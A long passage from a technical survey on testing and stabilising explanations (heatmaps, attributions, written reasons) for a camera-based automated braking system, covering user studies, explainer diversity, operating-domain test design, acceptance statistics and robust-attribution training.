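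The heatmaps were less useful for other faults. When the researchers gave a tenth of the training images the wrong label, the heatmaps for those images looked much like those from a network trained on the right labels (structural similarity of 0.73 to 0.99). Heatmaps for images of a kind the network had never been trained on could also look normal. This matters most for an operating domain, because a driver or engineer could not tell from such a heatmap that the network had not been trained on that kind of image.

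The researchers who found the sky and bamboo backgrounds in the heatmaps knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the misleading cue is not known in advance. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one of the classes. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

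Heatmaps could reveal a visible cue when the test images contained it, but they were less effective for the blur. On images without the cue, the explanations did not reliably separate defective networks from sound ones. The heatmaps also sometimes marked a tag that a sound network did not use. Engineers therefore need images that contain a suspected cue to confirm that a network relies on it. If a braking network reacts to flashing emergency lights but nobody has recorded images of them, its heatmaps may look normal throughout testing.

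*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that applies to every type of explainer and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explainers may be able to detect unknown cues.

More recent methods look for the causes of individual errors. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), a network mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Existing methods offered phrases such as "bird in motion", while the paper's method gave "wetland habitat", the background in most of the heron training photographs. On 100 misclassified images for each network, its phrases followed the network's behaviour more closely than the alternatives. This explanation exposes an error, but it helps only a reader who can see that the bird is a jay.

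*Less is More* (2025) searches for the smallest part of a misclassified image that would restore the correct answer. The search needs the correct label, so it can help engineers after an incident but not a driver during one.

### What people do with an explanation of a wrong output

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Of these, 47 included a comparison without heatmaps. In at least one condition, 55% of those 47 found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. These percentages overlap and don't measure the size of the effects.

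The task determined when heatmaps helped. They tended to help people judge the model, for example by predicting its answer, when the model was wrong. They helped people judge the image itself only when the model was right. An engineer looking for faults is judging the model, but a driver deciding whether there really is a lorry ahead is judging the image, and gets no help from the heatmap when the model is wrong, which is when help matters most.

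Several of the studies found that heatmaps made people agree with the model more often without making them more accurate, and some people accepted wrong answers as a result. In one study, medical experts saw disease in healthy images. In another, people agreed more with the model's uncertain answers and less with its confident ones. People also tended to assume the model was right if the heatmap marked an informative part of the image.

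Heatmaps did not help people understand why a model confused two similar species of fox, probably because the heatmaps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. A heatmap marks where the evidence is, but not how the network uses it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that focusing too heavily on faithfulness can make heatmaps less useful to people.

The studies by Adebayo and colleagues show how hard it is to turn a visible clue into a decision. In 2020, they asked 54 people whether they would recommend an animal classifier for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for three kinds of heatmap were:

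| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the background-reliant network marked the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the network. Participants rejected the network trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

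In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger study with 200 people and warned only some of them that the network might rely on a false cue. None of the explanations helped the unwarned participants detect it. Among the warned participants, only an explainer that tests for a named concept, such as "stripes", helped, and only when the cue was visible. Müller reads the two studies more favourably, because participants who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased network. Both readings suggest that heatmaps can raise doubts about a network but are not enough to make people reject it.

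Müller's review covers work up to February 2024 and excluded video. At least 62% of the studies tested laypeople, and most used everyday photographs. Drivers have less time than these participants but can also look at the road, so the effects may differ in size for drivers.

### A second explainer or a separate sensor

Littlewood and Miller's formula suggests choosing a second explainer that tends to mislead in different cases from the first. Suppose the second misleads as often as the first, in 2% of clear cases and 40% of wet ones, and the car shows an explanation only when the two agree. If they mislead independently within each slice, and always agree when both mislead, joint failures fall from 0.82% to 0.32% of cases. If the second explainer misleads in three-quarters of the cases where the first does, the rate falls only to 0.61%.

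The independent pair would also leave the driver without an explanation in 48% of wet-night cases. Disagreement between the explainers could serve as a warning, since the system is wrong in 12% of the cases where they disagree, compared with 2.9% overall. In this example, however, a warning triggered by a rain sensor and a clock would do better, because the system is wrong in 20% of wet-night cases. Disagreement is worth the extra computation only if it predicts errors within a slice, such as among wet-night cases.

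Different explainers may share a fault. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* groups occlusion, LIME and SHAP together because all three run the model on implausible inputs. Pairing one of them with a gradient explainer avoids this overlap, but both would still explain the same network from the same image.

A separate sensor removes that common cause. If the written explanation is "the lorry ahead is slowing" and radar shows that the lorry is keeping its speed, the car can withhold the explanation. This checks whether the explanation is true of the road, not whether it is faithful to how the network reached its decision. It would still catch the joint failure at the bridge.

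Using different sensors does not guarantee that they fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues argue that sensors based on different physical principles are less likely to break down together, but that this difference does not have the same effect on design faults in the software that processes their signals. A steel bridge, for instance, can produce both a strong radar echo and a dark shadow. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that deliberately different hardware could in theory fail together even less often than if the failures were independent. Whether a particular radar and camera do so has to be measured.

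Testing can also reduce the benefit of diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. If engineers improve the network and both explainers using the same recordings, the remaining failures may be concentrated in conditions missing from those recordings.

### Agreement as a sign of trustworthiness

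The correct explanation of a network's output is usually unknown, so agreement between explanation methods is an attractive substitute for checking against it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, take the argument for this from the philosophy of science, where the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different weaknesses give the same result, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

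They require explainers with the same purpose to give similar explanations for the same case, within a tolerance chosen for the application, and different explanations for cases or models that differ substantially. Without the second requirement, two explainers that always mark the car's bonnet would pass. Each explainer must first, on its own, give similar results for similar cases and different results for different ones.

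Even then, Schuster and Boge accept that all the methods may agree and be wrong. The randomised networks show how this can happen. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the image, so both can trace the outline of a bird, and agree with each other, whatever the network has learned.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports the further objection that scoring one explainer by its agreement with another assumes the second is nearly ideal. If it is not, a better explainer gets a worse score for disagreeing with it.

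A second model can be used instead of a second explainer, but because of the Rashomon effect, the two models' explanations can differ without either being wrong. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions could have substantially different attributions. Models of the same type agreed strongly, while models of different types agreed less, for example when one was a decision tree and the other was not. Agreement between two similar networks may therefore only reflect their common design.

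Disagreement is easier to interpret when the explainers address the same question about the same network, because at least one must be wrong and engineers know which cases to examine. It is still an open question how much engineers should trust agreement. Schuster and Boge propose measuring how often explanations that meet their conditions are correct on benchmarks where the right explanation is known. Networks with planted cues could serve as such benchmarks, as long as the tests include both wet nights and clear days and count cases where every explainer misses the cue.

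## Testing an explainer across its operating domain

A good benchmark result on someone else's network is weak evidence about the braking system's explainer. The system's engineers need to test it on their own network, in every part of the approved domain. This takes seven steps: writing a requirement, dividing the domain into slices, setting realistic disturbances, finding reference answers, running controls, counting failures and setting limits. The engineers should fix the requirement, the slices and the limits before they see any results, because almost any explainer looks good somewhere if there are enough slices and scores to choose from.

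### Writing the requirement

A requirement states who uses the explanation, for which decision, and what counts as misleading. The braking system needs at least two:

- The driver reads the sentence after the car has braked and decides whether to keep relying on the system. The sentence is misleading if it describes something that is not happening on the road, or if the car would have braked in the same way without the object it names.
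- An engineer uses the heatmap to decide which training data to collect. The heatmap is misleading if covering its highest-ranked region changes the braking less than covering some other region.

By the driver's definition, "Braking because of the shadow of the bridge" is not misleading, even though the braking was a mistake.

An explainer can suit one decision and not another. Munigety concludes that the dictionary features tested on reworded sentences are robust enough for monitoring the model but much less suitable for controlling it.

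The form of the explanation also has to fit the question. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) checks this before measuring anything else. SHAP, for example, ranks features but does not identify a root cause. On a driving model with disturbed inputs, SHAP put the actual disturbance among its top five features in only 52.9% of "silent failures", in which the path's endpoint moved by more than a metre but the written explanation stayed the same. An engineer trying to find out what went wrong with the camera would need a different kind of explainer.

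Requirements also need numerical limits. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a full set for SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. In 99% of five-image sequences, it must detect each pedestrian within 80 m in at least four images. A similar rule for sequences would suit the heatmap, because a driver may overlook one odd frame but not a heatmap that keeps jumping between objects.

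### Dividing the domain

SMIRK's domain is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, six parameters, such as the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle, gave 2,430 combinations. The engineers used pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values at least once, to reduce these to 25 scenarios. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

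However, twenty-five scenarios cannot cover every pair. Six kinds of pedestrian and five crossing angles already make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. The engineers may have left out pairs that could not lead to a collision, but the example shows why a tester should list the uncovered pairs instead of assuming that pairwise testing covers them all. Pairwise testing can also miss failures that need three conditions at once. For the braking system, it would include night with droplets on the lens and night with a motorcycle ahead, but perhaps not all three together.

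In a project presented by EASA (2024), researchers distinguished complete data, which sufficiently cover the whole domain, from representative data, which contain conditions about as often as they occur in use. They found a trade-off between the two. For example, when they added altered copies to a set of photographs of aircraft damage, they judged the set more complete but less representative. An explainer test therefore needs one sample that follows natural frequencies and another that covers rare conditions. The researchers also tried a graph-based search for the largest combinations of conditions missing from a dataset.

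The number of test cases for each slice should depend on harm as well as frequency. Suppose wet nights make up 4% of driving, and a misleading explanation is five times as harmful then as at other times. Multiplying frequency by harm gives wet nights a weight of 0.20 and all other driving 0.96, so wet nights should get about 17% of the test cases. The engineers use these weights only to plan the test, and use the natural frequencies to report how often drivers will see a misleading explanation.

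SMIRK's engineers rated harm partly by what the driver could still do. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can brake, but if it brakes when no pedestrian is there, the driver has no chance to prevent it. An explanation that appears after the braking cannot undo it, but it can cause harm later if it leads the driver to trust a system that brakes for shadows.

### Setting the strength of disturbances

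Testers often add noise and blur at round-number strengths, which may be far weaker or stronger than anything the camera produces. To measure the noise, the engineers can film an unchanging scene at each light level and calculate how much every pixel varies. For droplets and dirt, they need recordings from wet and salted roads. They can then test at a typical strength, at one that only 5% of recordings exceed, and at the limit of the domain.

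A domain limit on fog, for example, can be converted into an image setting. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as the distance over which 5% of a beam of light still gets through. Over a shorter distance *d*, the share that gets through is 0.05^(*d*/*V*). If the approval defines light fog as visibility of at least 300 m, a lorry 50 m ahead keeps 61% of its contrast at the limit. At a visibility of 100 m, the heavy fog of Priyadershi and Frtunikj's study, it would keep only 22%. Misleading heatmaps would count against the approval at 61% contrast but not at 22%, which is outside the domain.

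The engineers should test just inside the limit of each parameter, and also where two parameters are both near their limits, such as the thickest permitted fog on the darkest permitted road. Testing a few points just outside the limits shows whether the explanations deteriorate gradually or suddenly.

Measuring a sensor's errors is expensive, so some testers use the sensor's specification instead. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, added errors to the position at which a commercial self-driving truck perceived a nearby vehicle. The standard deviation of the error along the road was 1 m plus 2% of the distance, or 2 m for a vehicle 50 m away. They argue that a real sensor meeting this requirement would have smaller errors, so the truck should be at least as safe as in the test. This argument is weaker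 for explainers because, near a tie between two tail lamps, a tiny disturbance can flip a gradient explanation even when a larger disturbance in another direction would not. A specification also doesn't show how often each error occurs.

Simulated weather is a further problem because a network may respond correctly to an artificial image but use different evidence than it would in a real one. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, made ten artificial versions of each of 96 real road images and ran three networks on them. Their explainer looks for the smallest change to an image that shifts the output by a set amount, and marks the changed pixels. In 14.8% of the 2,880 comparisons, the artificial image scored well for appearance and output, but the explainer marked substantially different evidence. The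 expected share was 13.5% if those scores were unrelated to whether the evidence matched. A realistic image and a matching output were therefore almost no guarantee that the network used the same evidence. The images did not test weather, but the result is a good reason to include real recordings in every slice that depends on rain or fog.

### Finding reference answers

To decide whether an explanation is misleading, the engineers need to know what the output depended on. In a simulator, they can test this by removing one object at a time and rerunning the system. Manalu and colleagues did the same by editing camera images.

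In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) used more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes to measure how much PlanT 2.0's planned speed and path changed when they removed each object. PlanT 2.0 is a planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of images. Its plan also varies slightly with the order of the list, so they shuffled the lists to measure this variation. They counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the speed by more than 2.0 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 m on average. These thresholds were the 99th percentiles of the variation from shuffling.

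They then checked whether PlanT's attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each object internally, picked out the relevant objects. With the most sensitive setting, attention found 98.3% of them on straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, but only 47.6% at multi-lane intersections with two. Attention also tended to pick the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not it was relevant. Even with the most selective setting, when attention picked one object per scene, only 27.9% of its picks on straight single-lane roads were relevant.

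These references are open to dispute. An object that slows the car by 1.9 m/s, almost 7 km/h, counts as irrelevant. If two slow lorries block both lanes, removing only one may leave the plan unchanged, so neither would count as relevant. Testers can reduce the second problem by also removing objects in pairs.

The engineers testing the braking system also have to decide what "removing the lorry" means. To test the driver's sentence, they should remove the lorry together with its shadow and its reflection on the wet road. To test the engineer's heatmap, they should remove each separately, since the engineer wants to know whether the detection depends on the shadow. *What Do They See?* (2026) applies a similar method to camera images and the driving model Alpamayo 1, with measures designed to give stable results across random seeds.

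A planted cue provides a reference for testing an explainer without a simulator. Safaei and colleagues retrained a steering network on images with a small patch near the top left corner, whose brightness indicated the correct steering angle. The road in these images no longer matched the angle, so the network learned to rely almost entirely on the patch. On 60 new images, the share of the explanation that fell on the patch was 3.5 times what chance would give, compared with 0.9 times for the original network. The explainer had clearly detected the cue, but the patch covered 4.9% of the image, so 3.5 times chance is only about 17% of the explanation. The other 83% marked parts of the image that this network hardly used. A test that only requires a better-than-chance result would pass this explanation even though most of it is wrong.

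A second explainer is not a reliable reference. Safaei and colleagues repeated their comparison of real and artificial images using plain gradients as the explainer. For a network that finds drivable road, the two explainers largely agreed on where the evidence had shifted (rank correlation 0.87). For the steering network and a lane-line network, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.11.

A low score can also mean that the test is insensitive. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses this with pairs of sentences that differ by one emotional word, so the cause of any change in the model's judgement is known. The researchers check that the output moves in the expected direction before they score the explanations. The engineers can do the same by removing the vehicle ahead on an otherwise empty road. If the braking signal hardly changes,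 they need to repair the test before they judge the explainer.

### The arc furnace study

A simulator can also provide exact numerical values to check explanations against. *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation of an electric arc furnace, which makes steel. The simulation calculates the finished steel's carbon content from inputs such as arc power and oxygen flow. The researchers rewrote it so that software could differentiate it, which gave the true effect of each input in about 10,000 simulated batches.

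They added random noise to 90% of the data, trained models on it, and explained the models' predictions for the remaining 10%, which had no added noise. They repeated this 50 times. To score an explanation, they multiplied the value it gave each feature by that feature's input value, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, and did the same with the true effects. The score was 1 minus the mean squared difference between the two sets of results.

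Gradient-based explainers scored well when the model predicted well, and worse as noise reduced its accuracy. Averaging gradients over similar batches worked better than using a single gradient. For a model made of decision trees, a little noise improved both the predictions and the gradient-based explanations, perhaps because it smoothed what the model learned. LIME and SHAP did not match the true effects even without noise.

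Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that the result for LIME and SHAP is partly due to the score. The true effects are gradients, whereas SHAP divides the output among the inputs. For example, if *f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, the inputs are 3 and 1, and the baseline is zero, SHAP correctly gives 3 and 2. These values already include the size of the inputs, and multiplying by the inputs again gives 9 and 2.

The study's chance score of about 0.55 is also hard to apply to the furnace, because it comes from a problem with only two inputs. With two inputs, the rescaling always turns one value into 0 and the other into 1, so the score is the share of cases in which the explainer put the two in the right order. Guessing gets about half of them right. With ten inputs and evenly spread values, two unrelated explanations would score about 0.77.

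Most importantly, the reference describes the furnace, not the model. If a model has learned that oxygen matters less than it does, a faithful explanation of that model gets a low score. This is one reason the scores followed the models' accuracy. Such a reference suits engineers who want to learn about steelmaking, but the braking system's engineers want to know what their network used. They need to make the changes in the simulated scene and measure the network's response. The noise in the furnace study was also in the training data, so the results do not show how well an explainer works when a finished system receives noisy inputs.

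### Running controls

The engineers can judge other changes in the explanations by comparing them with the noise floor. To measure it, they can rerun the explainer on the same frame with different random seeds, and then on successive frames of a scene where nothing moves. They should do this in every slice, because a camera produces more noise in the dark.

Under the 99th-percentile rule that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used, about one harmless change in a hundred still exceeds the threshold. A scene with 20 irrelevant objects and two measures requires 40 comparisons, so the rule could falsely mark up to 0.4 objects per scene as relevant on average. Slices with many objects therefore need a stricter threshold than slices with few.

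Randomising the model's weights gives the low end of the scale. When Safaei and colleagues restarted their explainer from slightly different points on the same images, the explanations of the steering network had an average rank correlation of 0.82. When they randomised all the network's weights, the correlation with the original explanation was still 0.56. A correlation of 0.7 between dry and rainy images would therefore be less reassuring than it looks by itself, because it is about halfway between the figure for repeated explanations of the same image and the figure for a network that has learned nothing. The restart test used only six images, so the 0.82 is a rough estimate.

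The last control is to make changes that leave the meaning intact, such as repainting the lorry, swapping the advertisement on its side or altering the clouds. The engineers also have to confirm that each change was harmless by checking that the braking stays the same and that removing the lorry still has the same effect. When the explanations are sentences, the engineers should compare the object and the action instead of the words. "The lorry ahead is slowing" and "the truck in front is braking" give the same reason, although the fog study would have counted them as different.

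### Counting the four cases

In each slice, the engineers sort the test cases by whether the system was right and whether the explanation was misleading. The most important figure is the share of the system's errors that have a misleading explanation.

If the true rate of misleading explanations is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 5% and *n* = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%. So if engineers examine 59 errors and find no misleading explanation, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Quality Digest gives the general formula as *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence and *R* the share of good cases. For 95% confidence, the "rule of three" approximates the upper limit as 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug trials, where it also applies to subgroups of patients,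 as it does here to slices.

The number of cases needed to find 59 errors depends on how often the system fails:

| System error rate in the slice | Cases needed, on average, for 59 errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 295 |
| 5% | 1,180 |
| 1% | 5,900 |
| 0.1% | 59,000 |

The more accurate the system, the more cases it takes to test its explanations when it is wrong. The table gives averages, and a particular sample may contain fewer errors. At an error rate of 1%, the engineers need about 7,200 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least 59 errors.

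Some errors, such as missed vehicles, have no explanation to judge. If these make up 19 of the 59, only 40 explanations are left, and the upper limit rises from 5% to 7.2%. The engineers should report these cases separately, or an explainer could improve its score by producing no explanation.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, so 59 frames of the same car approaching the same bridge count as one error. Safaei and colleagues used 96 images from only three driving scenes, and they point out that adding images increased the statistical power but not the variety. The braking system's engineers should therefore count encounters rather than frames, preferably at different places and on different days.

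Testers can stage encounters that are rare. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes re-enacting an encounter 1,000 times on a test track, with the details drawn at random from a distribution learned from data. It estimates the failure rate as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2). If none of 59 errors has a misleading explanation, this estimate is 1.6%, while the upper limit is 5%. The estimate is useful for comparing explainers, but a safety requirement should use the upper limit.

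### Looking for errors on purpose

Collecting 5,900 random cases for each slice is wasteful if 99% of them contain no error. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method for selecting images that a classifier is likely to get wrong. DeepEST picks the first image at random from a large unlabelled collection. Each later pick has an 80% chance of being guided by signs of a likely error, such as low confidence or a large distance from the training data, and is otherwise random. In tests on five combinations of networks and datasets, it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of labelled images.

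The selected images contain far too many errors, so DeepEST corrects for how likely each image was to be selected. The braking system's engineers have to do the same. Suppose that a slice has 100,000 recorded cases, and the network has low confidence in 5,000 of them. The engineers check 500 cases from each group:

| | Recorded cases | Checked | Errors found | Misleading explanations among them | Recorded cases per checked case |
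|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 5,000 | 500 | 60 | 15 | 10 |
| Other | 95,000 | 500 | 2 | 1 | 190 |

In the raw counts, 16 of 62 errors (26%) have a misleading explanation. After weighting, the estimate is (15 × 10 + 1 × 190)/(60 × 10 + 2 × 190) = 340/980, or 35%. But a single case contributes 190 of the 340. If its explanation had been sound, the estimate would have been 15%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such estimates are right on average, but that with few simulations it is hard to know how far to trust them. The simple rule of 59 errors also does not apply to a weighted sample.

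The correction is needed for any sample that does not follow natural frequencies. One example is a sample with a fixed number of cases from each slice, an established method that *DeepSample* (2024) reviews. The correction works only if the recordings reflect how people drive. The random part of the sample matters because a search guided by low confidence will rarely find cases in which the network is confidently wrong.

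Engineers can also create errors in a simulator. In Warner and colleagues' study, a truck never crashed in 2,000 simulations of another vehicle cutting in under random noise. By the rule of three, its crash rate under that noise was below 0.15%. The researchers then trained two search methods to find disturbances that would cause a crash. The reinforcement learning method succeeded in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the diffusion model method in 3.1%.

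The method that found more crashes is not necessarily better for testing explanations. Its roughly 284 crashes tended to follow similar patterns, while the diffusion model found fewer but more varied crashes, caused by more likely disturbances. If the explainer handled one pattern well, 284 sound explanations would reveal little about how well it handles other errors. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that a search can miss less likely kinds of failure, which also biases the estimated failure rate. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of error that the search never found. Engineers should therefore group the errors by cause and report how many groups they tested. They can use the searches to find weaknesses, but should estimate rates from random or properly weighted samples.

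### Acceptance limits and new tests

The limit should follow from the requirement. For the driver's sentence, the engineers might require 95% confidence, in every slice, that fewer than 5% of the explanations of system errors mislead. They might set a separate limit for correct braking.

Allowing a few misleading explanations in a larger test can be more sensible than allowing none in a smaller one. If only 1% of an explainer's sentences about errors are misleading, it has a 45% chance of failing a test that allows none in 59 errors. A test that allows up to three in 153 errors gives the same confidence, and this explainer passes it 93% of the time.

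Testing many slices creates the opposite risk, that the explainer passes in a slice where it should fail. If the true rate is 5% in each of ten slices, the chance that at least one passes the 59-error test is 39%. To have 95% confidence in all ten results together, the engineers can test each slice at 99.5% confidence, which takes 104 errors per slice without a misleading explanation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula over the rule of three because the exact formula works at any confidence level.

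The final test also needs fresh data and, preferably, independent testers. SMIRK's developers trained its detector on three kinds of simulated pedestrian. Engineers from another company then verified it on three others, including a child and a construction worker. For the braking system, the final test should use lorries and stretches of motorway that were not used to develop the network or the explainer.

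Safaei and colleagues recommend treating the results of such tests asymmetrically. A failure can be enough to reject the evidence, while a pass removes only one concern. For the braking system, a pass applies to a particular network, explainer, camera and domain, and any change to these can require a new test:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network or new explainer settings | Reference answers, controls and counts in every slice |
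| Compressed network or new computer in the car | A comparison on the same frames, then a full test if the explanations differ by more than the noise floor |
| New camera, lens, windscreen or exposure setting | Disturbance strengths and every later step |
| New road type, country or weather limit | All steps for the new slices and their combinations with old conditions |
| Different mix of the same conditions | The calculation of domain-wide rates, with new weights |
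| New user or new decision | The requirement and every step that depends on it |

Engineers may overlook a change of computer because the network is nominally the same. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the network moves from the development computers to the hardware used in service. Guarantees about explanations should hold too, because compressing a network for that hardware can alter the gradients that some explanations rely on while leaving its outputs almost unchanged.

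The domain can also change without any decision by the manufacturer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car that has to take a tunnel under a river because its planned bridge is closed. If the approved domain does not mention tunnels, the engineers need to either add tunnels to the domain and test them, or keep the system out of them. Even when only the mix of conditions changes, reweighting the slices may not be enough. If winter also leaves a film of road salt on the windscreen, the rate within the wet-night slice may change, and the engineers need to collect new cases.

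## Making explanations more stable, and proving that they are

When an explainer fails its test, engineers can average its explanations without changing the network, or retrain the network so that its gradients change less. Both methods usually make explanations more stable, but neither guarantees stability. Mathematical proofs do, but only for a much narrower range of changes than an operating domain contains.

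### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivatives for a single pixel while they changed an image too slightly for a person to notice. The derivatives fluctuated strongly. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image *n* times and averages the gradients of the copies:

*E*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x* + *εₖ*), where each *εₖ* is normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*.

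For the two tail lamps, with *σ* = 0.1, the exact average is (0.53, 0.47) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.47, 0.53) at (0.99, 1.00). Between the same two points, the plain gradient jumped from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The ranking still reverses, but a driver would hardly see the heatmap change.

SmoothGrad computes a separate gradient for each noisy copy of the input. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Using 50 copies per frame for a camera at 30 frames a second would require 1,500 gradient computations a second. Even with 50 copies, some sampling noise remains. For the input (1.00, 0.99), SmoothGrad would rank the dimmer lamp first in about three runs out of ten.

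Averaging also blurs the explanation. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score, so SmoothGrad in effect explains a smoother network than the one in the car. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the result slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient. The loss of precision may be larger for faint objects. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, which is 26 to 51 brightness levels. If a tail lamp in light fog is only 15 levels brighter than its surroundings, the noise in every copy is larger than that difference, and the heatmap may miss the lamp even though the network relies on it.

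Dark images pose a further problem because half of a black pixel's noisy values fall below zero, outside the range of the network's training inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats such values as a source of noise that SmoothGrad itself adds, and puts its share at up to 12.6%. Clipping the values to the valid range avoids impossible inputs, but then the noise can only brighten a black pixel.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their heatmaps by eye, on 200 images, so their evidence concerns plausibility. They also found that training a network on noisy images made its heatmaps cleaner, and that combining this training with averaging made them cleaner than either did alone.

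### Smoother networks

The curvature argument suggests rounding off the corner of the ReLU. The usual replacement is the softplus function,

softplus(*z*) = (1/*β*) ln(1 + e^(*βz*)),

which approaches the ReLU as *β* grows. The tail-lamp score max(*x*₁, *x*₂) equals *x*₂ + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), so it contains one ReLU. With a softplus and *β* = 10 in its place, the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) is (0.52, 0.48), almost the same as SmoothGrad's average, and takes only one computation. But the score itself rises from 1.00 to 1.06. In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

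Engineers can also penalise curvature during training by adding the size of the matrix of second derivatives to the training error. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) notes that computing this matrix exactly is very slow, so most researchers estimate it. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combined an estimated penalty with softplus units and weight decay, which made explanations change visibly less under random noise. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* instead widens the gaps between the feature scores, so only a larger disturbance can reorder them.

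In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026), Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour compared several repairs on photographs from ten classes. They used ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each image, they searched for the small change that most altered the pattern of the gradient heatmap while keeping the output nearly the same. A sensitivity of 0 means the pattern stayed the same, and 2 means it reversed.

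| Method | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activations during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activations added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Training on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
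| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Softening the ResNet50 after training made its heatmaps perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance. Engineers could use the original network for braking and the softened copy only for heatmaps, but at this setting the heatmaps would explain a network that can't recognise what is in an image.

The gradient penalty made training about four times slower, while a large learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, added almost no training time. Near a minimum with curvature *h*, a training step with learning rate *η* multiplies the remaining error in a weight by 1 − *ηh*, so the error shrinks only if *h* is below 2/*η*. With *η* = 0.1, training can settle wherever the curvature is below 20, and with *η* = 0.5 only where it is below 4. This limits curvature with respect to the weights. It also bears on the inputs,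 because a network's first layer multiplies weights by pixels, so small changes to either have similar effects. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the flatness carries over to the inputs under idealised assumptions.

The gains in accuracy should be treated with caution. The comparison lists a tuned learning rate for every method except ordinary training, so tuning ordinary training better might have closed part of the gap. All the networks were also trained from scratch on a small dataset.

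The improvement often failed to carry over to explanations that use a transformer's attention weights, which always add up to 1. If the weights are concentrated on one patch of the image, an attack can move nearly all of that total to another, but it can move little to any one place if they are spread evenly. Large learning rates concentrated the attention, making it easier to move. Removing the rule that the weights add up to 1 allowed the gains to carry over, but engineers then cannot reuse a pretrained transformer.

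### Penalising changes in attribution

Training can also target the explanation directly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, minimised

prediction error + *λ* · max Σ |IGᵢ(*x*, *x*′)|, for all *x*′ near *x*.

IGᵢ(*x*, *x*′) is the integrated-gradients score of pixel *i* for the change in prediction error between *x* and *x*′. Each training step searches for the neighbour *x*′ with the largest total score across pixels, then adjusts the weights to reduce that total.

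Without the absolute values, the scores add up to the change in prediction error, and with *λ* = 1 the formula becomes ordinary training on attacked images. That training allows large changes in attribution as long as the positive and negative changes cancel.

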